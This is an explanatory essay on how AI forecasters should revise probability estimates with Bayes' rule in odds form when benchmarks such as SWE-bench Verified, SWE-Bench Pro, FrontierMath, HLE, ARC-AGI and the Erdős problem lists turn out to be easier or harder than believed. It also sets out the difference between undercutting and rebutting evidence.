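# How Forecasters Should Update When a Benchmark Proves Easier Than Believed

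## Forecasts, benchmarks and the weight a passed test carries

People who forecast the progress of artificial intelligence (AI) rely heavily on tests. Suppose a forecaster gives a 15% chance that AI systems will be doing most AI research within two years. A new system then solves a set of mathematics problems that specialists had thought were years out of its reach, and the forecaster raises the estimate to 27%. Some months later, many of the problems turn out to be much easier than the specialists had believed. The score is still correct, but it shows less ability than the forecaster thought. Something like this happened in 2024 and 2025 with FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. The forecaster now has to decide what to do with the 12-point increase. Probability theory gives a definite answer for the simplest version of this question.

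### Forecasting a date

A forecast of when something will happen is a probability distribution over dates. The forecaster divides 100% among the possible years, "much later" and "never". The *target event* is the event whose date is being forecast, here AI systems doing most AI research. The figures below are invented for a forecaster writing at the start of 2027.

| Period | Chance that the event happens in this period | Chance that it has happened by the end of it |
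|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 6% | 6% |
| 2028 | 9% | 15% |
| 2029 | 12% | 27% |
| 2030 | 13% | 40% |
| 2031 | 12% | 52% |
| 2032 to 2036 | 23% | 75% |
| Later or never | 25% | – |

The *median* is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. The running total is 40% at the end of 2030 and 52% a year later, so the median falls late in 2031. The chance of arrival within two years is the running total at the end of 2028, which is 15%. This is a *tail probability*, the probability of an extreme outcome, here a very early arrival. Neither number determines the other. A second forecaster could put 3% on the first two years and more on 2029 to 2031, and end up with the same median. The most likely single year is 2030, although this forecaster thinks it 60% likely that the event will not have happened by the end of that year.

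Published forecasts have the same lopsided shape. In *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord (2026) described a forecast held at the time by Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and former OpenAI employee, for when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The distribution peaked in 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that such AI would arrive by then. The median was 2030, and the middle 80% ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

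Newspapers have confused a forecast's most likely year with its median. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described superhuman AI arriving in 2027, which was their most likely single year, though their medians were later. Several newspapers then compared that year with a newer median, which made a real delay look longer than it was. Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, corrected the error in early 2026 in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

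Small probabilities need as much care as medians, because unlikely things happen. In August 2026, the most aggressive model-based forecast from Lifland, Halstead and colleagues gave less than a 4% chance that by November AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 or more. By November, they had concluded from a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that the speed-up had reached that size (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). They all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

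### Benchmarks and milestones

Nobody can test today whether AI will be doing most AI research in 2028, so forecasters look for things they can check sooner. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute has a series of questions on the forecasting website Metaculus built around one "ultimate question", which asks whether AI will cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. The series also includes the four nearer-term indicators that an earlier study, with 21 AI experts and a group of skilled generalist forecasters, had found most informative. Even good indicators can be weak. In *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, which brought together sceptics and people worried about AI, one of the best indicators was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the two camps by 2030, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

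The usual indicator of AI capabilities is a score on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the phenomenon a benchmark is meant to measure from the task that stands in for it and the metric that scores the task. In GSM8K, an older mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether an answer exactly matches the correct one. A *milestone* is a stated result, such as a 90% score or a competition medal, that forecasters treat as a sign of progress.

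Results like these move forecasts. In 2021, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project had a median of about 2060 for transformative AI. By July 2022, Lifland had moved it to about 2050, having "badly underestimated" progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecast when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Lifland's forecast moved from early 2032 to mid-2030 and Kokotajlo's from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because AI systems were completing ever longer software tasks in METR's tests. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) described forecasting from task length as serviceable but with "huge weaknesses". One was that nobody knows what length of task corresponds to the target event, or whether any finite length does.

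The same worry applies to benchmarks in general. Psychologists use the term *construct validity* for how well a test score supports claims about what the test is supposed to measure. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 53.4% came with some evidence of construct validity, and fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites this review to support its claim that many benchmarks are "largely useless".

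That goes too far for a forecaster's purposes, because a missing justification leaves a score's value unknown rather than showing it has none, and scores do support narrow claims. In a 2026 podcast from the research group Epoch AI, Greg Burnham, who leads its benchmarking team, argued that a model that does well on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer with a web search, will do well on similar questions, and that people go wrong when they read much more into the score. Burnham's colleague Tom Adamczewski admitted making this mistake. If someone had said in 2020 that AI would reach 50% on such questions, Adamczewski would have predicted "much, much bigger" effects on the economy and society than followed.

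In a survey, 421 forecasters predicted where several benchmarks would stand at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's analysis of the results (2026), they did well. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual figure was 40.7%. They were less accurate about real-world consequences, expecting three leading AI companies to reach a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion when the actual figure was $30.4 billion. A forecaster can therefore predict scores accurately and still overestimate or underestimate the effects that accompany them. Epoch AI also observed that people who think advanced AI is far off do not necessarily expect slower progress on benchmarks. Some of them, such as Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, think benchmarks are a poorer guide to when advanced AI will arrive. Two people can therefore agree about every score and still disagree by decades about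 that date, because they give a passed test different weight.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Weight has an exact meaning here. The *odds* of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 80% is odds of 0.8/0.2, or 4. The *likelihood ratio* of a result is how many times more probable the result is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule, the basic law for revising a belief on new evidence, then takes the short form found in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Prediction and Odds* (2022):

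new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

*Diagnostic tests performance indices* (Habibzadeh, 2025) gives the example of a blood test for prostate cancer. The test is positive in 72% of men who have the disease and 7% of men who don't, so the likelihood ratio of a positive result is 0.72/0.07, or about 10.3. For an 80-year-old whose probability of cancer was 80% before the test, a positive result raises the odds from 4 to about 41, which is a probability of 98%. For a 25-year-old who started at 0.5%, the same result raises the odds from about 0.005 to 0.052, a probability of only 5%.

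Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the new *log-odds* equal the old log-odds plus the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. In base 2, the unit is the bit. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* explains that a result twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false adds one bit, whatever the starting belief. The blood test adds 3.4 bits for both men, moving the older man from 2 bits to 5.4 and the younger from −7.6 to −4.3. The shift looks unequal on other scales: the older man's probability rose more in percentage points (18 against about 4), while the younger man's rose more in proportion (tenfold, against an increase of roughly a fifth).

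Several results add up in this way only if they are independent of each other given whether the claim is true, a condition that MIT OpenCourseWare states. Benchmarks can easily violate it. If the same shortcut works on two mathematics tests, a system that has found it will pass both, and the second pass adds much less evidence than the first.

### How often would a weaker system pass?

The forecaster in the opening example treated the mathematics test as a sign of whether a system could carry out original research without human help. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the forecaster initially gave the new system a 20% chance of having this ability, which is odds of 1 to 4, or −2 bits. How much a pass should change that estimate depends on the test.

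| Kind of test | Systems with the ability pass | Systems without it pass | Likelihood ratio | Bits added | Belief after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 80% | 10% | 8 | 3 | 67% |
| Easier | 90% | 45% | 2 | 1 | 33% |
| Everyone passes | 100% | 100% | 1 | 0 | 20% |

A pass on the easier test provides one bit of evidence instead of three, even though systems with the ability pass it more often than the hard one, because systems without the ability now pass 45% of the time. The strength of the evidence depends only on the ratio between the two groups' pass rates. Arbital's *Introduction to Bayes' rule* gives a medical example in which a positive result from a test that detects 90% of the sick and wrongly flags 30% of the healthy is exactly as strong as one from a test with rates of 60% and 20%. If every system passes a test, a pass provides no evidence of ability, however hard the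 questions look.

People may tend to overlook the pass rate of the weaker group. *From is to ought, and back* describes a classic experiment in which participants faced two equally likely diagnoses and learned how often one symptom occurs under the first, say 65% of the time. They could then ask for one more number. On the standard reading, the useful number was how often the same symptom occurs under the second diagnosis, but researchers reported that participants chose to learn how often a second symptom occurs under the first. Crupi and colleagues have since disputed that reading, arguing that the researchers misapplied the Bayesian standard. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that people are generally irrational, but it does show that the symptom's rate under the other diagnosis is easy to leave out.

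The forecaster still has to turn a belief about the ability into a forecast of the target event. Suppose the event has a 35% chance of happening within two years if the system has the ability and 10% if it does not, and suppose the score is evidence about the date only through what it shows about the ability. Before the test, the overall chance is 0.2 × 0.35 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 15%, the figure in the table of dates. After a pass on a test that looks hard, the belief in the ability is two-thirds and the chance of the event is 27%. With the easier test, the belief is one-third and the chance is 18%. The hard-looking test's likelihood ratio of 8 for the ability becomes only about 2 for the target event, because the event may not happen even if the system has the ability, and can happen without it.

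A forecaster who had all these numbers would go from 27% down to 18% on learning that the test was the easier kind. Real forecasters almost never have them, which leaves three questions open. How much of an earlier update should forecasters undo when they can only guess how hard the test is? Which parts of the forecast should change, since a median and a two-year probability may respond differently? What errors do people make when they try to reverse an update?

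## How a benchmark can be easier, or harder, than it looked

A forecaster who learns only that a fifth of a benchmark's questions were flawed cannot tell whether to think more or less of the systems that took it. Suppose a system scores 45 on a test of 100 questions, and 20 of the questions prove to be bad. If the answer key was wrong on those 20, and the grader marked the system's correct answers as mistakes, the system got 45 of the 80 sound questions right, or 56%. If the system had instead seen the answers to those 20 in its training data and repeated them, it got only 25 of the other 80 right, or 31%.

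A benchmark is easier than believed when systems without the relevant ability can score well on it, which makes a good score weaker evidence of that ability. It is harder than believed when capable systems lose points they should have earned. A low score is then weaker evidence that a system lacks the ability, and a high score may be stronger evidence that it has the ability than the forecaster thought.

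### Coding tests that reject correct work

SWE-bench, a coding benchmark from 2023, takes its tasks from real repairs to open-source software. A model receives a description of the problem and the code from before the repair, and has to write its own fix. It succeeds if the repaired code passes tests it never sees. Some of those tests were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

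Scores on the new set climbed quickly and then slowed, and the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% over six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 tasks that o3, an older OpenAI model, had not solved reliably in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details that the description didn't specify. One task asked for a diagram tool to read a certain kind of label in Python code, and its tests required a function called "get_annotation". The description never mentioned that name, so a correct solution that used another one failed. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description. For example, one task's tests covered three faults in a mathematics library when its description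 mentioned only one. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

The 59.4% is a share of the 138 audited tasks, which comes to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If all 82 were impossible, no system working only from the descriptions could score above 83.6%, and the best score was already close to that. The slowdown was therefore poor evidence that progress in coding had stalled.

OpenAI also sampled tasks that models had failed, so it was more likely to find tests that reject correct work than tests that accept incomplete work, which models usually pass. Suppose a hypothetical 500-task benchmark has 50 tasks with overly strict tests, 50 with overly lenient tests and 400 sound tasks. A system passes 10% of the strict tasks, 98% of the lenient ones and 75% of the sound ones. Of the 146 tasks it fails, 45 have overly strict tests and only one has an overly lenient test.

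In this example, the system scores 71%. An auditor who removed only the 46 flawed tasks found among its failures would raise the score to 78%, above the system's 75% on sound tasks. The auditor would also have to check a sample of passes, because examining failures can't reveal undeserved passes.

### Answers in the training data

OpenAI found reason to doubt some of the passes, because its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django, the software under repair, had gained such a parameter around version 4.1. An unstated requirement makes a task harder to solve from the description alone, so a pass suggests that the system had other information.

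The likely source is *contamination*, the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in a model's training data. SWE-bench is especially exposed to it because both the tasks and the original repairs are public. To look for more cases, OpenAI had its model GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns to try different prompts. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash recalled one fix down to the line numbers from only the task's identification number. Because GPT-5 had seen the answers, OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5 had not revealed too much.

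These results prove that the models had seen some of the answers, but they don't show how much this raised the scores. OpenAI found signs that exposure made success more likely but gave no figure for the overall effect. It still concluded that gains on the benchmark no longer reflected meaningful gains in real software development, and it stopped reporting scores. This leaves forecasters with two opposing errors. The unfair tests found in the audit lowered scores by up to 16 percentage points, and contamination raised them by an unknown amount.

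### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. Leading models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, enough to move many forecasts. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the results. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision that 200 were broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a parallel review, five engineers looked at each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

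Most of these flaws made models score lower than they should have. Some tests were overly strict, some descriptions omitted a requirement, and others pointed models towards the wrong behaviour. *Low-coverage tests* can instead raise scores, because they check too little of the requested feature and an incomplete solution can pass. The agents' review put them at 4.1% of the benchmark and the engineers' review at 9.4%, the largest difference between the two reviews.

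Even the higher figure explains only a small part of the rise in scores. If models had passed every low-coverage task undeservedly, subtracting those passes would lower the final score by about 9 points to near 71%, three times the starting figure. The tests were also just as lenient eight months earlier, when models scored 23.3%. The rise could still be less impressive than it looks if the filter missed lenient tests, since a task that models pass shows fewer signs of trouble, or if newer models had seen more of the answers. OpenAI had found some contamination in SWE-Bench Pro during its earlier audit, but it was rarer and milder than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model could recite a complete fix.

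A model can also score above 70% on a benchmark with 30% broken tasks. The leading model's score of 80.3% means it passed 587 tasks, but the engineers had left only 482 unchallenged, so it must have passed at least 105 that they considered broken. Low-coverage tests could account for about 69 of these passes, which leaves at least 36 on tasks with other flaws. A model can sometimes satisfy an unstated requirement by following the conventions of the surrounding code, or because it has seen the original fix. "Broken" therefore covers tasks that are impossible, merely unfair, or too easy, and a forecaster needs a breakdown by type to know what to do with the score.

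### Wrong answers in mathematics and science

On FrontierMath, a computer checks only the final answer, which is often a whole number. A lucky guess therefore earns the same point as a full derivation, and the computer marks a correct solution wrong if the answer key has an error.

Errors of this kind were common. In May 2026, Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It released a corrected second version on 12 June. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board and the ranking of models stayed similar. Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest model, reached 87% on the main set and 88% on Tier 4, the hardest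 problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company's later model of that name scored 98% on Tier 4.

Old FrontierMath scores therefore understated what models could do. The 40.7% that forecasters had accurately predicted for the end of 2025 came from the uncorrected version. If every error had turned correct answers into failures, the highest possible score would have been 58%, and a score of 40.7% would mean that the best model had solved about 70% of the sound problems. The 70% is an upper limit, because some errors may not have affected the score.

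People learned in 2024 and 2025 that many of the problems were easier than their reputation, and the corrections do not change that. The number of problems a model can solve is a separate matter from how difficult those problems are. A forecaster who had overestimated the difficulty and trusted the answer key would have made two errors in opposite directions, and there is no reason to expect the errors to be equal in size.

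Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 difficult questions from many academic fields, had similar faults. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts check its questions and answers. They confirmed 668 items as they stood, revised 1,143 and classed the remaining 689 as uncertain. In each subject they revised, most of the faulty answers were simply wrong. One question concerned a method for speeding up language models, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. It asked what fraction of the drafted pieces the second model would accept if the two models were identical. The original answer was "less than 1", on the grounds that computer chips introduce small numerical differences, but in theory the answer is exactly 1.

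The models' accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points on items with a corrected question or answer. GPT-5.2, for example, went from 14% to 52%. Over the whole benchmark, the average gain was 7 to 10 points, and the models' ranking did not change. A gain of that size can still change the outcome of a forecast about a threshold. GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the original HLE and 43% on the corrected one, so it passed 40% only on the corrected version.

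The gain on corrected items may be somewhat too large. Zhai and colleagues compared the answer key with answers from several AI models to help find suspicious items, and they used models to suggest some of the repairs. A wrong answer in the key was less likely to attract attention if the models gave it too. Auditing failed coding tasks has a similar problem, but it is milder here because human experts also reviewed the items and made the final decisions.

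### Shortcuts in ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI is meant to test whether a system can work out an unfamiliar rule. Each task in its first version shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The system must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid.

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, says a much less capable method can solve many of these tasks. In a 2020 competition, 49% of the hidden tasks were solved by at least one team, and all of those teams used some form of brute-force program search. Such a program tries huge numbers of combinations of simple operations, such as rotating or recolouring a shape, until one combination reproduces the examples. The programmer supplies much of the insight by choosing the operations, so the program itself needs very little. ARC Prize also warned that the hidden set had only 100 tasks, had not changed since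 2019 and had received about 10,000 submissions, which gave entrants a chance to tune their programs to it.

The 49% combines the successes of different teams. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper on the benchmark's second version, reports that the best single entry solved only 20%. The discovery therefore means that a score of 20% on the first version loses most of its value as evidence, while a score of 90% loses much less, because no program search in that competition came near it. For any shortcut, a forecaster can similarly ask what score it reaches on its own and how far the new system exceeds that score.

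A weakness in the first version of ARC-AGI doesn't necessarily carry over to later versions. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the current version, and used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. A forecaster would need evidence that a simple method also does well on ARC-AGI-3 to discount that result.

### Open problems that few people had tried

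An unsolved mathematical problem has no answer key that could be wrong, but its difficulty is largely a guess. Contestants' results show how hard an International Mathematical Olympiad problem was, but an unsolved problem has no comparable record, so people often judge its difficulty by its age. The mathematician Thomas Bloom has collected on a website 1,217 problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996). The collection became an informal benchmark when AI systems began to solve some of the problems in late 2025.

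The mathematician Terence Tao urged caution in January 2026, after GPT-5.2 Pro had solved Erdős Problem 728 more or less on its own. According to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*, Tao pointed out that the Erdős problems differ in difficulty by "several orders of magnitude" and that nobody had seriously studied many of the easier ones. A problem may have stayed open for 50 years because few people read the paper it appeared in, rather than because generations of mathematicians tried and failed to solve it. Tao estimated that AI tools at the time could solve 1% to 2% of the open problems with little human help.

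Some of the problems listed as open already had solutions. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that on Christmas morning in 2025, an undergraduate announced that an AI system had solved Problem 333, and within hours another user of Bloom's website found that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. The article also describes a team led by Google DeepMind that ran its Gemini model on 700 supposedly open problems and reported four new solutions and nine old ones that people had forgotten. By the time Scientific American reported on the trend, AI tools had helped to get about 100 Erdős problems marked as solved, mostly by searching the literature. Finding a forgotten proof is useful, but it is evidence of a different ability from inventing one.

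These caveats apply less and less to recent results. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim from 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, agree that many of the problems AI had solved were obscure and needed only small changes to familiar techniques, but they make an exception for this one and two others, which had been the subject of numerous papers and partial results. In November, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models proved the Riemann hypothesis. Binder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, calls it arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics, so neglect can't explain that result.

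### Successes without a count of failures

Tao also warned about *reporting bias*, the tendency to publish successes and keep quiet about failures. A weak system can produce an impressive result if it tries enough problems. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of solving any given problem and tries 650 of them. It will almost certainly solve at least one, and will solve six or seven on average. Someone who hears only about the successes cannot distinguish this system from one that tried ten problems and solved seven. If almost any system would have had a success to announce, the announcement has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

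Researchers have begun to publish how many problems their systems attempted. A second DeepMind team announced in May 2026 that its system had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, about 2.5%. Adamczewski and Bloom found that some of the nine were parts or variants of larger problems, so the system had unambiguously resolved four problems in full. In October, OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the model had tried about 4,000, a success rate of about 9%. OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. These results are remarkable whatever the number of attempts, but a forecaster needs that number to estimate how likely the model is to solve the next problem.

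FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch AI released in September 2026, fixes the list of problems in advance. Bloom chose 68 problems, about a tenth of those still open, for their interest and apparent difficulty. A model gets one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It has to write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, or 3%. The other four models, including Claude Fable 5.1, solved none.

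GPT-6 Astra brought its total to five solved problems in further attempts with larger budgets and varied set-ups. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that these attempts and the benchmark run together cost over $220,000. If Epoch AI had published only the five solutions, readers would not have known that 172 completed attempts at other problems on the list had failed. The results also show how unreliable an expert's impression of difficulty can be. GPT-6 Astra solved Problem 74 in all six of its attempts, once for only $47, although Bloom had picked it by the same standard as the 63 problems the model never solved.

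The 3% may understate the model's mathematical ability, because a system can find a correct argument and still fail to write it in Lean. The original proof about unit distances took 18 pages, and the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines. GPT-6 Astra did far better in a test that did not require Lean. In October 2026, First Proof (2026) gave it ten research problems that were known to have solutions of at most 12 pages. It solved seven, or 70%, for a total of $36. The gap between 70% and 3% reflects differences in both format and problems, and it shows that forecasters can infer little about a test's difficulty from the phrase "research-level mathematics".

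By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of Bloom's 68 problems, many of them in OpenAI's October release, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). That is 25% of the list within about two months, so the problems were closer to reach than the 3% suggested. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, though, because the 3% is one model's success rate with one attempt and a fixed budget, while the 25% counts every solution by anyone, at any cost and after any number of attempts. Later models may also learn the 17 solutions in training. To avoid this contamination, Epoch AI plans to compare models only on problems that were still unsolved when their training data ended.

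The table shows which way each kind of discovery should move an estimate of a system's ability, compared with taking the reported result at face value.

| Discovery | Estimate of ability | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A shortcut or a lucky guess can earn points | Down | What score does the shortcut or guessing reach on its own? |
| The training data contained questions or answers | Down | Can the model recite the answers? How does it do on tasks newer than its training data? |
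| Tests accept incomplete work | Down | How many passes survive a fuller test or an expert's review? |
| Few people had tried the open problem | Down | How many serious attempts and partial results are there? Did an old paper already solve it? |
| Developers left out the failures | Down | How many problems did the system try, how often and at what cost? |
| The answer key is wrong | Up | How do scores change on the corrected items, and did the auditors also check items that models got right? |
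| Tests reject correct work | Up | Would an expert accept the failed solutions? |
| The task has an unstated requirement | Up after a failure, possibly down after a pass | Could a system infer the requirement, or must it have seen the answer? |
| The format demands an extra skill, such as writing proofs in Lean | Up after a failure | How does the same system do on similar problems in another format? |

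## Why lost support is not evidence against

A forecaster gives a 20% chance that a new AI system can do original research in mathematics, and raises it to 60% when the system passes a test. The forecaster then learns that weaker systems often pass the same test. This weakens the reason for raising the estimate, so the estimate should fall from 60%, but not below 20%. The system did pass, and nothing the forecaster has learned suggests that it is less able than first supposed.

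### Undercutting and rebutting

The philosopher John Pollock developed this distinction in a series of works that began in 1967, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*. He studied reasoning in which the evidence supports a conclusion without guaranteeing it. Someone who has seen many swans, all white, can reasonably conclude that all swans are white. A black swan in Australia would overturn that conclusion, even though the earlier swans were still white. Pollock called information that overturns a conclusion in this way a *defeater*.

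Defeaters come in two kinds. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, Pollock imagines that an ornithologist called Herbert reports that not all swans are white. The report is a *rebutting* defeater for the belief that all swans are white, because it is a reason to think that belief false. Simon, whom Pollock regards as very reliable, then says that Herbert is incompetent. Simon's remark is an *undercutting* defeater, because it is a reason to doubt that Herbert's report is a reliable guide to the color of swans. It is not a reason to think the report false, since an incompetent ornithologist can be right by accident.

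Sturgeon's *Undercutting Defeat & Edgington's Burglar* gives an example closer to forecasting. A pollster asks 1,000 randomly chosen Texan voters how they will vote, and 87% say Republican. The pollster concludes that roughly 87% of Texans will vote Republican, then discovers that the respondents chose their answers by flipping coins. (The example is artificial, since 1,000 fair coins would almost never come out 87% one way.) The poll is now worthless, but the discovery doesn't suggest that the Democrats will win. The pollster should go back to the forecast that past elections and other polls support.

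News that a test was easy is like the news about the coins, while news that the system has failed at real research is like Herbert's report. Both can lead a forecaster who has already moved to 60% to the same lower probability. Suppose the system fails a separate research trial, which systems with the ability fail 20% of the time and systems without it fail 80% of the time. The likelihood ratio of the failure is 0.2/0.8, or one quarter, which cuts the forecaster's odds from 1.5 to 0.375, or a probability of 27%. The news that the test was easy also justifies 27%, as shown below. But the two pieces of news would have different effects on a second forecaster who still holds the original 20% and has not heard that the system passed anything.

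| News | Forecaster who knew of the pass | Forecaster who did not |
|---|---|---|
| The test was easier than believed | 60% to 27% | Stays at 20% |
| The system failed a separate trial | 60% to 27% | 20% to 6% |

Forecasters can check this by asking whether the news would have changed the forecast of someone who had never heard of the pass. If not, the news only takes away support that the pass had provided, and it can't justify a forecast lower than the one they held before the pass.

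### Replacing the likelihood ratio

A forecaster who receives undercutting evidence should replace the old likelihood ratio with the corrected one and change nothing else. In the invented example, the forecaster believed a system with the ability would pass the test 60% of the time and one without it 10% of the time. The true figures were 90% and 60%.

| | Pass rate with the ability | Pass rate without it | Likelihood ratio | Odds after a pass | Probability |
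|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the forecaster believed | 60% | 10% | 6 | 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 | 60% |
| As the test really was | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375 | 27% |

Counting systems gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 systems like this one, 200 have the ability and 800 don't. The easier test is passed by 180 of the 200 and 480 of the 800, for a total of 660. If we know only that a system passed, the chance that it has the ability is 180 out of 660, or 27%.

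Whenever the corrected likelihood ratio lies between 1 and the old ratio, the forecast should end up between its starting point and its present value, in this case between 20% and 60%. Staying at 60% would mean still assuming that weaker systems pass 10% of the time, when they actually pass 60% of the time. Dropping below 20% would mean treating a pass as a sign of inability, although systems with the ability still pass more often than systems without it. Even if the two groups passed equally often, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the forecast would return to exactly 20%.

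How much of the update this undoes depends on the scale. In percentage points, the forecaster removes 33 of the 40, or 82% of the rise. In log-odds, the update shrinks from 2.6 bits to 0.6 bits, a reduction of 77%. The calculation is safer in odds or bits, because the number of percentage points to remove depends on the forecast's probability when the news arrives.

It will often have moved by then. Suppose that, between the pass and the news, the forecaster learned something unrelated to the test with a likelihood ratio of 2, which raised the odds from 1.5 to 3 and the probability to 75%. Going back to 27% would throw that evidence away. The forecaster should instead multiply the current odds by the corrected ratio divided by the old one:

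3 × (1.5 / 6) = 0.75

This is a probability of 43%, the same as if the forecaster had known the true pass rates all along.

The exception to "everything else" is evidence that overlaps with the test. Suppose the system had also passed a second test with a ratio of 6, and the forecaster had multiplied by both ratios to reach odds of 9, or 90%. If the second test proves to contain the same questions as the first, passing it adds no evidence, and the forecast should fall to 60%. Each ratio was correct for its own test, but the forecaster should not have multiplied them together. If the questions also prove easy, the forecaster should correct the one remaining ratio, which lowers the forecast to 27%.

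A forecaster who revises the belief about the ability should also revise every forecast that depends on it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* describes chains of this kind, in which one belief rests on a second and new information weakens the support for the second. The earlier figures put the chance of AI doing most AI research within two years at 35% if the system has the ability and 10% if it doesn't. With those figures, the pass raised the forecast from 15% to 25%, and the news about the test should lower it to 17%.

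The rule works the same way for failures. Suppose that systems with the ability fail a coding test 40% of the time and systems without it fail 90% of the time. A failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.44, so a forecaster who gave a system a 20% chance of having the ability should lower that to 10%. An audit then shows that the test rejects many correct solutions, as OpenAI's audits found for many tasks in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, and that the true failure rates are 80% and 95%. The corrected ratio is 0.84, and the forecast should rise to 17%. It shouldn't go above 20%, because failing an unfair test is not evidence that the system has the ability.

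### When a fall below the starting point is right

A forecast should sometimes end up lower than it began. The simplest case is when a system was reported to have passed the test but actually failed. The forecaster then has to replace the pass with a failure, as well as correct the pass rates. On the easier test, a system with the ability fails 10% of the time and one without it fails 40% of the time, so the ratio is one quarter and the forecast falls to 6%. If the test had been as hard as the forecaster first believed, a failure would have lowered the forecast only to 10%. In this example, the easier test makes a pass weaker evidence of ability and a failure stronger evidence against it.

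The same news may also undermine evidence behind the forecaster's starting probability. Suppose the forecaster first gave the system an 11% chance of having the ability, or odds of 1 to 8, and raised it to 20% because the system passed an earlier test with a ratio of 2. If an audit shows that every system passes the earlier test, and that the later one has a ratio of only 1.5, the odds should be 1/8 × 1 × 1.5, or about 0.19, which is a probability of 16%. Both corrections only reduce or remove support, and the result is still above the original 11%.

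News is harder to handle when it both undercuts the pass as evidence of the ability and counts against the ability itself. Philosophers call this *hybrid* defeat. Suppose the test is easy because a shortcut gives the right answers, and systems with the ability seldom use the shortcut because they can solve the problems properly. The next table splits the pass rates of 90% and 60% by method.

| How the system passed | Systems with the ability | Systems without it | Likelihood ratio | Belief in the ability |
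|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using the shortcut | 20% | 55% | 0.36 | 8% |
| Without the shortcut | 70% | 5% | 14 | 78% |
| Method unknown | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 27% |

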